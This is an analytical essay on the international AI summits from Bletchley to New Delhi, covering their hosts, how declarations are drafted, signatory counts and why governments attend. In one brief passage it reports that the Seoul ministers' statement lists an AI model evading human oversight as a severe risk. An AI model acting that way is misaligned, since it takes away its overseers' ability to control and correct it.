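# Why states attend international AI safety summits, and what hosting and attending them achieves

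## What are the AI summits, and what is convening power?

The AI summits are international meetings where governments, joined by companies and researchers, discuss artificial intelligence and try to agree on a joint text about it. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It wanted to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and the serious harm that might come from misusing them or losing control of them. South Korea, France and India have each hosted a summit since, and each changed the name, the subject or both.

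| Date | Place | Official name | Host and co-host | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul (leaders met online) | AI Seoul Summit | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | France, with India | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
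| 16–21 February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | India | AI Impact Summit Declaration (the "New Delhi Declaration") |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva | Geneva AI Summit | Switzerland | None yet |

The gaps between meetings have lengthened each time, from about six months to nine, then twelve, then sixteen before Geneva.

### A series without an organisation

Most regular international conferences are attached to an institution. Governments adopted a climate convention and gave it a secretariat, which now organises the yearly climate conferences. The AI summits began without such an institution and still have none, as Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. This policy memo was written shortly before the Paris summit by people who thought the series a success and wanted to give it more structure. It draws on a workshop that included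 organisers of the earlier summits, so it is more reliable on how the summits were run than on how successful they were.

The summit series has no members, secretariat or voting rule. States attend at the host's invitation, and being invited to one summit doesn't entitle a state to attend the next. There is no common budget, so each host funds its own summit. Switzerland's government, the Federal Council, estimates the cost of the main event in Geneva at around 6 million francs.

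Countries volunteer to host the summits ad hoc. At the end of the Bletchley summit, the UK government, as chair, named South Korea and France as the next two hosts. India co-chaired the Paris summit and then hosted the next one. In January 2026 the Swiss government said it was willing to host the 2027 summit and left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting three weeks later (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). There the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that Geneva was ready, and Swissinfo (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates would follow in 2028.

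The limited continuity between summits comes from successive hosts helping each other. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, India co-chaired the Paris summit with France, and Switzerland worked with India to prepare its own bid. Velasco and colleagues wanted to formalise this cooperation with a "troika" of past, present and next hosts and a small permanent staff.

### How a summit text comes about

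The host writes the first draft of the summit's text and decides which objections to accommodate in the next one. It exchanges drafts for weeks or months with sherpas, the personal representatives who prepare a summit for a head of state or government and negotiate on the leader's behalf. (The name comes from the Himalayan mountain guides.)

France began by consulting widely. President Macron appointed a special envoy, Anne Bouverot, and five thematic envoys worked under her with groups of officials, companies, academics and campaigners. The French government told its EU partners in the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024) that these groups had been sending in suggestions since June 2024. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI diplomacy in the G7, the UN and elsewhere, Natorski (2025) finds that outsiders contribute to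 early drafts, but governments usually settle the final wording among themselves.

The European Commission cannot endorse a summit text for the European Union until the member states agree. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the steps this took for the Paris summit. On 19 November 2024 the Commission gave notice that it intended to attend the summit and endorse its outcome. Ministers authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. It presented drafts to the member states' telecommunications experts on 14, 21 and 31 January, collected their written comments, and submitted a final version on 4 February. All the member states then approved the endorsement in writing, and the procedure closed on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written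 Procedure* (2025). The copy circulated the next day, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), still began "Participants from XX countries", with the number not yet filled in.

Much the same happened in New Delhi. A revised draft of 10 February 2026, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has "A", "B" and "C" in place of the endorsing countries. Apart from these placeholders and a few slips that were later corrected, such as "complimentarily", it matches the final text, which India published through its missions (for instance in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026)). This suggests that a declaration's wording is close to final before leaders arrive, while the list of endorsing countries is still open. However, the EU is only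 one participant, and the United States or China may well bargain later and harder.

Governments do not vote on the statement at that point, and none can veto it. A government that dislikes the text can press the host to change it, and can decline to sign if the host doesn't. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the London defence institute RUSI, cites a *Times* report that the United States had set conditions on what the Paris statement could mention. Neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

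A signatory to a summit declaration is a government or international organisation that has told the host it endorses the text, usually without physically signing anything. As the New Delhi summit drew to a close on the Friday, the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, would not disclose the declaration's text but did discuss the number of endorsers. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he told reporters, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. The declaration came out late on the Saturday, as Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported. Signatories can also join after a declaration is published. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) counted three additions within days, and New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after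 that summit.

### Declarations, statements, commitments and treaties

The different kinds of summit document are easiest to compare at Seoul, where participants issued several in two days. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reprinted the governmental ones together in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

On 21 May the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration. It is short and backs cooperation on safety in broad terms, and its weight comes from the rank of the people behind it. A statement of intent about cooperation between AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced AI systems, was attached. The next day ministers from a larger group agreed a ministerial statement, which ranks lower but is much more specific. It describes possible severe risks, such as a model that helps someone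 make a biological weapon or one that evades human oversight. The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, with proposals to be ready before the Paris summit. A reader looking for something that can be checked later will often do better with the ministers' text.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, also from Seoul, are voluntary promises by companies, not governments. Governments helped to bring them about and "note" them in the leaders' declaration.

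Of these instruments, only a treaty creates legal duties. The obvious example in AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention, which binds the states that ratify it. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The convention's drafters consulted widely, but they excluded observers once the hard bargaining began, at the request of the United States, which did not want its negotiating positions made public. No AI summit has attempted a treaty.

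Hosts also publish summaries of their own. The British chair's statement from Bletchley is one of these, and it needed no other government's endorsement.

### Convening power and soft law

Convening power is the ability to bring governments, companies and experts into one meeting and shape what they discuss, without authority to bind them. The host exercises it mostly before the meeting, by choosing the guests, setting the agenda and drafting the statement. Britain published five objectives for the Bletchley summit on 4 September 2023, eight weeks ahead, and listed a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI first. Governments that accepted the invitation accepted that this was the subject. The host cannot make guests endorse a result they dislike. France gathered most of the world's AI powers in Paris, but could not get the United States or Britain to sign its statement.

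Every summit declaration is soft law, the usual term for written international commitments that are not legally binding. Drafters take some care to make this clear. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi Declaration, which is only a few pages long. The European Commission calls such texts "non-binding instruments" and has a set procedure for approving them.

Governments like soft law because no court enforces it and no parliament has to ratify it. They can therefore agree it within months, and alongside governments they would never join in a treaty. For example, the United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi text. Soft law can still have consequences, because others can cite it against the governments that agreed to it, or build on it. Velasco and colleagues argue that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI drew on the commitments from earlier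 summits. How much effect a text can have depends a good deal on its verbs. The Seoul ministers "plan to collaborate" on something with a date attached, so they can fail to do it. In New Delhi the endorsing governments mostly "take note" of platforms and playbooks, and it is hard to see how they could fail to do that.

The summits share the field with several other forums:

- The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, through what it calls the Hiroshima process.
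- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, has had a recommendation on AI since 2019, which some non-members have also adopted.
- The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments agreed to create in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, is open to every member state.
- The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which began in The Hague in 2023, deal with armed forces; a footnote to the Paris statement limits it, like its predecessors, to civil uses.
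- The World AI Cooperation Organization is a Chinese initiative of 2025 with its seat in Shanghai.

Velasco and colleagues defended the AI summits on the grounds that none of these forums dealt specifically with the most capable systems. That is a reasonable argument for the meeting Britain held, but it gets weaker as later hosts add topics.

### Four results, and whether the meeting caused them

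Governments and journalists tend to use the phrase "a successful summit" for several different achievements. Attendance is who came, and at what rank. Signature is who endorsed the text. Follow-through is what a government or company did afterwards to keep its promises. A lasting institution is a body or regular publication that continues after the host has turned to other things.

Attending a summit, signing its statement and acting on it do not imply one another. The United States attended the Paris summit but did not sign. New Zealand signed the Bletchley Declaration, although the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) does not list it among the countries represented. A government can also sign and then do nothing, or build a safety institute that it was going to build anyway.

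That last possibility is the problem of additionality. A summit's additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the meeting, including the months of preparation for it. The question applies to all four results, even attendance, since two ministers who talked in Seoul might have met at the G7 a month later. If the wording is mostly settled beforehand, a good part of what a summit contributes is probably the deadline it sets.

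The week of the Bletchley summit shows how hard it can be to tell what a summit caused. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American foreign policy institute, credited the summit with spurring other jurisdictions to act, and listed what happened around it: the White House issued an executive order that obliged some companies to report on their most powerful models, the G7 released its draft code of conduct, and a forum of leading AI companies named its first director. But timing alone is weak evidence, and it's weaker for some of these events than for others. The G7 had been discussing AI since 2016, as Natorski recounts, and the Hiroshima process was already under way, so its code would very likely have appeared that winter without a summit. The executive order is harder to judge. An order of that length takes months to write, which suggests that the substance was coming anyway, but the White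 House may well have hurried so that its delegation had something to bring to Bletchley, in which case the summit changed the order's date but little of its content.

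## Who attended each meeting, and who signed?

Twenty-eight countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, and ninety have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. Attendance grew from about a hundred people to several hundred thousand, although those two figures don't measure the same thing.

The signatories in the table are the countries on each host's most recent list. International organisations have a separate row because hosts differ in which ones they accept, and because a combined total would count some governments twice when the EU and its members both sign, as they often do.

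| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries present | 28 | At least 28 | Over 90 | Over 100 |
| Highest level | Leaders and ministers | Leaders online, ministers in person | Leaders and ministers | About 20 leaders, 45 delegations led by ministers |
| People | About 100 planned | Unclear | Over 1,000 | About 600,000 by the official count |
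| Countries endorsing | 28 (29 since October 2024) | 10 (leaders' text), 27 (ministers' text) | 58 | 90 |
| Organisations endorsing | EU | EU | EU, African Union Commission | EU, International Fund for Agricultural Development |
| United States | Present, endorsed | Present, endorsed both texts | Present, did not endorse | Present, endorsed |
| China | Present, endorsed | Present, endorsed neither text | Present, endorsed | Almost absent, endorsed |

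The table has no row for invitations because hosts tend to publish who came and who endorsed, but not whom they invited. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) described the meeting as being for "a small number of countries", together with academics, campaigners and companies that had already given the subject some thought. A government's absence from Bletchley is therefore weak evidence of its attitude, since it may not have been invited. Paris and New Delhi drew people from around half the world's states, so staying away from those summits is more likely to have been a choice.

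### Why the published counts differ

Britain's list of those represented at Bletchley contains 28 countries and the European Union. The UK government (2023) gave the same count when it announced the declaration on the summit's first day. But ministers also told the UK Parliament about "28 governments", which could include or exclude the EU.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed guests from the day before the opening, names 27 governments besides the British one, so it also totals 28, by coincidence. It includes New Zealand but not Chile, whereas the UK government's list of countries represented includes Chile but not New Zealand. New Zealand may be missing from the second list because it had held an election in October 2023 and was still between governments. It signed the Bletchley Declaration late, on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the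 EU.

On 11 February 2025 the press service of the Élysée, the French president's office, published an English list of 73 signatories for the Paris summit. The list included countries, UN bodies, campaign groups, research institutes and the AI company Hugging Face. Fifty-eight of the entries were countries, but Estonia appeared twice, so the list named 57 countries.

Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported the Élysée as saying that more countries might still sign, and at least one did. An evidently later version of the list of signatories, with the same date, adds Cambodia and removes a duplicate entry for Estonia. It also drops the companies, the campaign groups and most of the international organisations, including the UN and the OECD, leaving 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French text, the Élysée's *Déclaration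 sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and the English copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) list the same 60 signatories.

Most of the other Paris totals follow from choices about what to count. *From AI safety to AI action*, published by the compliance news service GRIP, gives 60 countries, which counts the EU and the African Union Commission as countries. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories, which matches the first list if one counts Estonia twice and stops after the last intergovernmental body.

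The figure of 61 is harder to explain. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted "61 countries and regional blocs". It may have added the three regional bodies on the first list (the European Commission, the African Union Commission and the Council of Europe) to the list's 58 country lines, but this is a guess. The Emirati newspaper Aletihad (2025) then gave 61 as the number of countries that attended, which is a different quantity.

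On Friday 20 February, India's IT minister expected at least 70 signatories to the New Delhi Declaration, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, TIME, 2026). The next evening, the state broadcaster announced 88 in *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026). These were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor regions.

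IANS counted 91 signatories by 24 February, after the later additions of Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. The copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade has 89 names, including Bangladesh but not the other two, so it must date from after Bangladesh joined and before they did. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) also includes Colombia, for a total of 92.

These discrepancies involve only a handful of names and are no reason to think better or worse of a summit. Whether EU member states endorsed individually matters much more. Six of them endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and five endorsed the Seoul ministers' statement, while all 27 endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts alongside the EU itself. Thirty more countries endorsed in Paris than at Bletchley, but EU members account for 21 of the increase, and the EU had already endorsed the Bletchley text as a body. Excluding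 EU members, 22 countries endorsed at Bletchley, 22 in Seoul, 31 in Paris and 63 in New Delhi. By this measure Paris was a modest expansion, and most of the growth came in India.

### The United States and China

The United States and China both attended the Bletchley summit and endorsed its declaration. The United States sent its vice president, Kamala Harris, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent were also on the guest list.

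Six months later, China attended the Seoul summit but didn't sign the ministers' statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signatories, and notes separately that Chinese officials, academics and companies took part in person and joined the day's safety discussions. The United States endorsed the ministers' statement and the previous day's leaders' texts, including the annex that the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

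In Paris the positions were reversed. The United States did not sign, and Vice President JD Vance spoke dismissively of "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). China sent Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing and signed.

The United States was back among the signatories in New Delhi, but it sent a lower-ranking representative, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office. He said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings takes the US endorsement of the declaration as a sign that Washington may accept cooperation as long as it is voluntary and non-binding.

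China's record in New Delhi is stranger, because it endorsed the declaration but was, in Perrigo's words, "all but absent" from the summit itself. A participant quoted in *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". Both sources note that the summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, as does NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026), which describes relations between the two countries as "contentious but warming". The holiday is surely part of the explanation, but it's hard to say how large a part, because India had formally invited China months before, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit* reported, and Beijing could have sent a vice-minister despite the holiday.

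Bletchley is therefore still the only summit to which both powers sent strong delegations and whose text both endorsed. The New Delhi draft had circulated before the summit, so Beijing could agree to it without sending anyone senior.

Eighteen countries have endorsed a text at every summit, if the ministers' statement counts as the Seoul text: Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, the Netherlands, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. New Zealand is the nineteenth if its late signature counts. Britain, which started the series, is not in the group, and neither are the United States and China.

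Coverage of Paris focused on the American and British refusals to sign, but Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also missing from the list of signatories. All four had endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement. They may have refused, missed the deadline, or sent nobody with the authority to agree. The first three were back on the list in New Delhi, but Türkiye was not.

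### Who was missing

Three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile) were represented at Bletchley. No country from the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific islands was. The smallest country represented by population was Ireland, with a little over five million people. In Seoul, the same three African countries endorsed the ministers' statement. Mexico also endorsed it, but Brazil did not. No African or Latin American country signed the leaders' texts. The ten countries that did were the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea.

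The best-known measure of this gap comes from a group of experts formed by the UN in October 2023. In the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which came out that September, they looked at seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
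- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministers' statement (2024)

Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had joined none of the seven. They were 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one of the 23 in Eastern Europe. All 29 states in the "Western European and Others" group had joined at least one.

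The advisory body left out UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, all of which came from bodies with nearly universal membership. So the 118 countries were outside the smaller groups but still had some part in AI diplomacy. Only seven countries belong to all seven initiatives, but that is the highest number possible, because one of the initiatives is a G7 statement that only the G7's seven member countries could have joined.

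UN Geneva's *UN moves to close dangerous void in AI governance* (2025) repeated the figure of 118 a year later, as the UN prepared to launch its Global Dialogue. That figure is now out of date, but the New Delhi list allows a rough correction. Only six African states were in any of the seven initiatives in 2024, and twelve have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, so at least six of those twelve must be newcomers. The same subtraction gives at least five newcomers in Latin America and the Caribbean and at least fourteen in Asia and the Pacific. Adding New Delhi to the advisory body's sample would therefore reduce the 118 to 93 at most. The true figure is probably lower, because the subtraction assumes that every state already involved in 2024 endorsed the New Delhi text, and some, such as Nigeria, did not.

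The number of African signatories rose from three at each of the first two summits to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. Latin America and the Caribbean had two at each of the first two, four in Paris and thirteen in New Delhi. The New Delhi signatories also include very small states: Bhutan, Fiji, Maldives, Seychelles and Liechtenstein (population about 40,000). Nigeria, the most populous country in Africa, endorsed the first three texts but not the fourth, and South Africa endorsed only the Paris statement.

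Endorsement is also a limited form of representation. The advisory body wanted more countries to play a meaningful role in decisions, but governments that endorsed after the summit closed, such as Guatemala and Costa Rica, can have had little influence on the wording. More than half of the UN's members (103) have not endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including 42 African countries.

### From a hundred delegates to an open exhibition

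Matt Clifford, one of the main organisers of the Bletchley summit, wrote a month beforehand that there would be around 100 attendees. His reasons, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), were that the venue was small and he wanted a focused meeting. The places were to go in roughly equal shares to ministers, company heads, academics and civil society.

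The confirmed guest list has 27 foreign governments, 46 universities, think tanks and other civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and seven international organisations. One person from each of these 120 bodies would have exceeded Clifford's figure, and ministers bring staff. Still, everyone there had been invited, and the British government knew who they were.

The Paris statement refers to "participants from over 100 countries", including business people, researchers and campaigners, so a country could be counted even if it sent no officials. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives a similar figure of "over 90" other countries, but neither figure shows how many governments attended. The usual figure for individual attendance is over 1,000, which appears in Wikipedia's article on the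 summit.

India's summit was free and open to anyone who registered, and it had more than 250,000 registrations by the opening Monday, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis (2026). S. Krishnan, the senior official at the IT ministry, said the government had not restricted registration because it never expected so many people to want to come.

Estimates of attendance vary by a factor of two. Brookings, whose staff took part, gives 300,000. On the Friday, the IT minister claimed that the exhibition had drawn more than 500,000 visitors (News On AIR, *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement*, 2026). The final official figure is about 600,000 in person, plus 900,000 views online, according to *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) from NeGD, the Indian government's e-governance division. The higher figures may count entries rather than people, in which case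 a student who came on three days counts three times.

Whatever the right number is, it mostly reflects public interest in AI in and around Delhi, and that interest made the delegates' work harder. Perrigo describes long queues, roads closed for motorcades and delegates who could not get to their own panels. When the organisers restricted entry at short notice on the Thursday, apparently for security reasons, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall that was more than half empty.

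The fair included a more exclusive plenary session for governments, where Kratsios gave his speech. This is the part of the New Delhi summit that can fairly be compared with Bletchley. *India AI Summit 2026 Hailed as Grand Success, Showcases Global Leadership* (2026) quotes India's foreign ministry spokesman, who counted 20 world leaders, 45 ministerial-level delegations and a hundred countries in all. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, gives the number of ministers as 60, which is compatible with the spokesman's count if some delegations brought more than one. The leaders who attended included those of Brazil, France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka.

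Attendance grew several thousandfold, while the number of governments represented grew about fourfold. Over 100 delegations came to New Delhi and 90 countries endorsed the text, which suggests that about ten governments attended without endorsing. The real number is probably higher, because the 90 include China and may include other governments that endorsed without sending much of a delegation.

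## Why do governments accept the invitation?

Attending an AI summit takes little more than plane tickets and a few officials' time. A government that attends joins no organization, pays no dues, and can leave without signing the final statement, as the United States did in Paris. Even a weak reason to go is therefore enough, and most governments probably had several. Few have published their reasons, so the main evidence is whom they sent, what those delegates said, and what the governments did in the months around the summit.

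### Why informal meetings are easy to join

The political scientists Felicity Vabulas and Duncan Snidal use the term "informal intergovernmental organisations" for groups such as the G20, whose members meet repeatedly at a high level without a treaty or a secretariat. *Organization without delegation* (2013) argues that states choose these groups to protect their sovereignty, keep control of information, move quickly and avoid building a bureaucracy, whose staff may develop aims of their own. An earlier draft, *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), assumes that states prefer a weaker institution unless they need something only a stronger one can supply, such as an independent monitor to detect cheating.

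The AI summits may not count as such an organisation. The 2013 article excludes conference series because attendees are invited guests, not members. The definition in Vabulas and Snidal's *Cooperation under Autonomy* (2020) still excludes ad hoc conferences but includes recurrent meetings of people senior enough to commit their governments. One of its examples is the 1975 Rambouillet meeting, which its organisers planned as a single event but which grew into the G7. The AI summits recur, ministers attend them and the guests agree joint texts, but the guest list changes every time, which puts them just outside the definition. A G20 member that skips a meeting keeps its seat at the next one, whereas a guest at an AI summit has no seat to keep, so its reasons for going have to come mostly from the particular meeting.

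Governments also use informal arrangements for subjects they take seriously. Of the 149 informal organisations that Vabulas and Snidal catalogued, 32% deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of formal ones. States seem most drawn to informal arrangements where they most want to protect their freedom to act.

The theory explains why governments are content with this kind of meeting. It doesn't explain why any one of them bothers to turn up.

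### Six motives and what each predicts

| Motive | What a government with this motive would do |
|---|---|
| Learning about the technology | Send scientists and regulators, and lose interest once the findings are in print |
| Access to companies and money | Come when the company heads come, and go home with agreements |
| Status | Send the most senior person it can, especially to the biggest meetings |
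| Influence over the text, including blocking it | Work on the drafts for months, and need little presence on the day |
| Selling technology or winning partners | Send trade officials, and announce offers to the other guests |
| Showing voters that it is acting | Publicise its attendance at home, and time domestic measures to the summit |

Learning was the official purpose at Bletchley, which was believable in 2023, when few governments had staff who could judge what the newest models might do. The 2011 draft predicts that informal meetings are most useful when states are unsure both about the world and about what other states want, as they were about frontier AI that autumn. The motive has weakened since. Before the New Delhi summit, Britain published the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science by an expert panel under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who then presented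 it at the summit, according to Brookings. Ministers could have read the report at home, but they couldn't easily learn there how other governments had taken it, and that may be the better reason to travel.

The heads of the leading AI companies were certainly in New Delhi to do business. Perrigo describes them as in "dealmaking mode", and many companies announced partnerships during the week. But the partners were Indian companies, and the speeches focused on the Indian market. This is good evidence of what a host can gain, but poor evidence of what visiting governments can. A minister from Kenya or Chile could meet the same executives, but the accounts of the week record no deals for such visitors.

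No government admits to attending for status, so the obvious way to measure how much status matters is the rank of the delegation. If prestige were the main attraction, larger summits should draw more senior delegates. But the United States and China both sent someone more senior to Paris than to the far larger summit in New Delhi. Status may matter more to small states, whose representatives seldom attend meetings with twenty leaders, but published counts of delegations don't show whether it does.

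A government that wants to shape the declaration has to start early, because the wording is nearly settled by the time leaders arrive. The European Commission spent about ten weeks on the Paris text before the summit opened. This motive explains why sherpas are busy before a summit, but it hardly explains attendance, since a government can send its comments by email. The comments carry weight because the host wants that government among the signatories. The American conditions on the Paris text, if press reports are right, relied on this. A small state can make the same objection, but its absence from the list would harm the host less.

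The way governments write about AI gives some support to the last motive, reassuring voters. Natorski finds that joint texts from the UN, the OECD and military forums all present AI as inevitable and as the start of a new era, which makes inaction look dangerous. A government that has signed several such texts would find it awkward to explain staying away from a summit. But almost every government issues a press release about almost every summit, so these releases are weak evidence of why governments attend.

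### What Michael Kratsios took to New Delhi

The selling motive has by far the strongest evidence, because the American delegation more or less announced it. Kratsios brought Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt and Ambassador to India Sergio Gor, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The Commerce Department assembles the packages of American technology that the administration wants to export.

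*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) is best known for rejecting global governance, but Kratsios also spent a good part of the speech urging other governments to give up their focus on risk and their pursuit of self-sufficiency. He argued that the focus on risk protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and he complained that the UN's Global Dialogue kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". Some governments hope to build the whole "AI stack" themselves, from chips and data centres to models and applications. He told them that no country could do this and that those who tried would fall behind.

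He wanted national rules specific to each sector, and he said that Americans would not trust AI without safeguards for children, workers and intellectual property.

What he offered in place of global governance was a set of programmes to help other countries buy American:

- **The American AI Exports Program**, which already existed, gained a National Champions Initiative. The Commerce Department will build a partner country's leading AI companies into the package it sells to that country.
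- **Finance** for buyers who can't afford the equipment. Kratsios named the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation, the Trade and Development Agency, the Millennium Challenge Corporation and a new fund at the World Bank.
- **The Tech Prosperity Corps**, a branch of the Peace Corps, will send technical volunteers to help importing countries put AI into public services such as health and farming.
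- **An AI Agent Standards Initiative**, run by the government's standards agency, NIST, will work with industry on standards for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

The offers are less substantial than the list suggests. Neither the speech nor the White House announcement gives an amount for any of them. The two documents also list different lenders. The announcement leaves out the Trade and Development Agency and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, and adds the State Department and the Small Business Administration. The Small Business Administration exists to help small American firms, which suggests that some of the money is for sellers. Kratsios named no country that had agreed to buy anything.

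Still, Kratsios had good reasons to make the pitch in person. Ministers from around a hundred countries were there, many of them from the developing countries that the new finance was meant for. By his figures, more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI services live outside the United States. India was a good place for the pitch because, as he reminded his audience, the Biden administration's export rules had put it in a second tier of buyers and Trump had repealed them.

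The main obstacle to more sales was also political, which made it a subject for a summit. Many governments feared depending on American technology and called the alternative "sovereignty". Kratsios adopted the word, but used it to mean owning good equipment and keeping the data at home, whoever made the equipment. "They build it; it's yours," he said of American companies and their data centres. Brookings, whose staff had recommended that Washington adapt its exports to local needs, read this as a willingness to do so. A less friendly reading is that he redefined sovereignty so that American products would satisfy it.

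He gave up almost nothing by attending. He had warned governments against joining "purely symbolic" international efforts, and his own government then endorsed a declaration made up largely of voluntary commitments and items to note. Such a declaration could not get in the way of the export programme.

One weakness in the case is that the administration had launched the export programme before the summit and could have announced the additions in Washington at any time. The summit gave the administration an audience and probably a deadline. It is unknown whether the summit led to any sales that American diplomats would not have made anyway.

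### Choosing between rival forums

The Trump administration sent no delegation to the UN climate conference in Brazil in November 2025, the first time the United States had stayed away, according to Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP30?* (2025). Three months later it sent a senior team to the AI summit in New Delhi. So it does not attend international meetings out of habit, and something about the AI summit appealed to it that the climate conference lacked.

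One possible explanation comes from research on rival institutions. In *Contested multilateralism*, Morse and Keohane (2014) observe that states unhappy with an international body often move to an existing forum that suits them better, or create a competing one, instead of acting alone. Their threat to leave has to be credible, which is easier for powerful states. Morse and Keohane call this contested multilateralism when three conditions hold: an institution with established rules already exists, a dissatisfied coalition moves its activity elsewhere, and the rules of the two institutions conflict.

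The AI summits fit these conditions poorly. Britain held the first one before governments had agreed to create the UN Global Dialogue, so it can't have begun as a challenge to that body. Neither forum has binding rules that could conflict with the other's. Kratsios was not trying to make the summit a rival to the UN. He closed by hoping that the pursuit of sovereign AI would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy", which makes the summit a convenient place to meet customers individually.

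The theory does explain why a state prefers one forum to another. In *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016) distinguish states that dislike an institution's policies from states that dislike its political order. Kratsios voiced both complaints, but the second was more fundamental. He would still have objected to centralised control even if a more optimistic UN dialogue had met his objection to fear. A summit without members, votes or staff gives an American official very little centralised control to object to.

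### China

China had a larger presence at the New Delhi summit than press accounts suggest. According to I-AIIG, the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a Vice Minister Chen attended and held talks with other governments and international organisations. Officials from the foreign and science ministries and the Chinese embassy also attended. China had sent a vice minister to Bletchley too. Journalists who saw hardly any Chinese participants may have been looking mainly at the companies and the exhibition hall.

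The Institute's account suggests that one motive is influence over the text. Its vice dean, Liang Zheng, was the Chinese expert in the summit's working group on "Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency". He took part in several rounds of consultation and made detailed recommendations on the group's results and the summit's final documents, which is the early work one would expect from a government that cares about wording. China then endorsed the declaration. It is not public which of Liang's recommendations were adopted, so it's impossible to say how far China got what it wanted.

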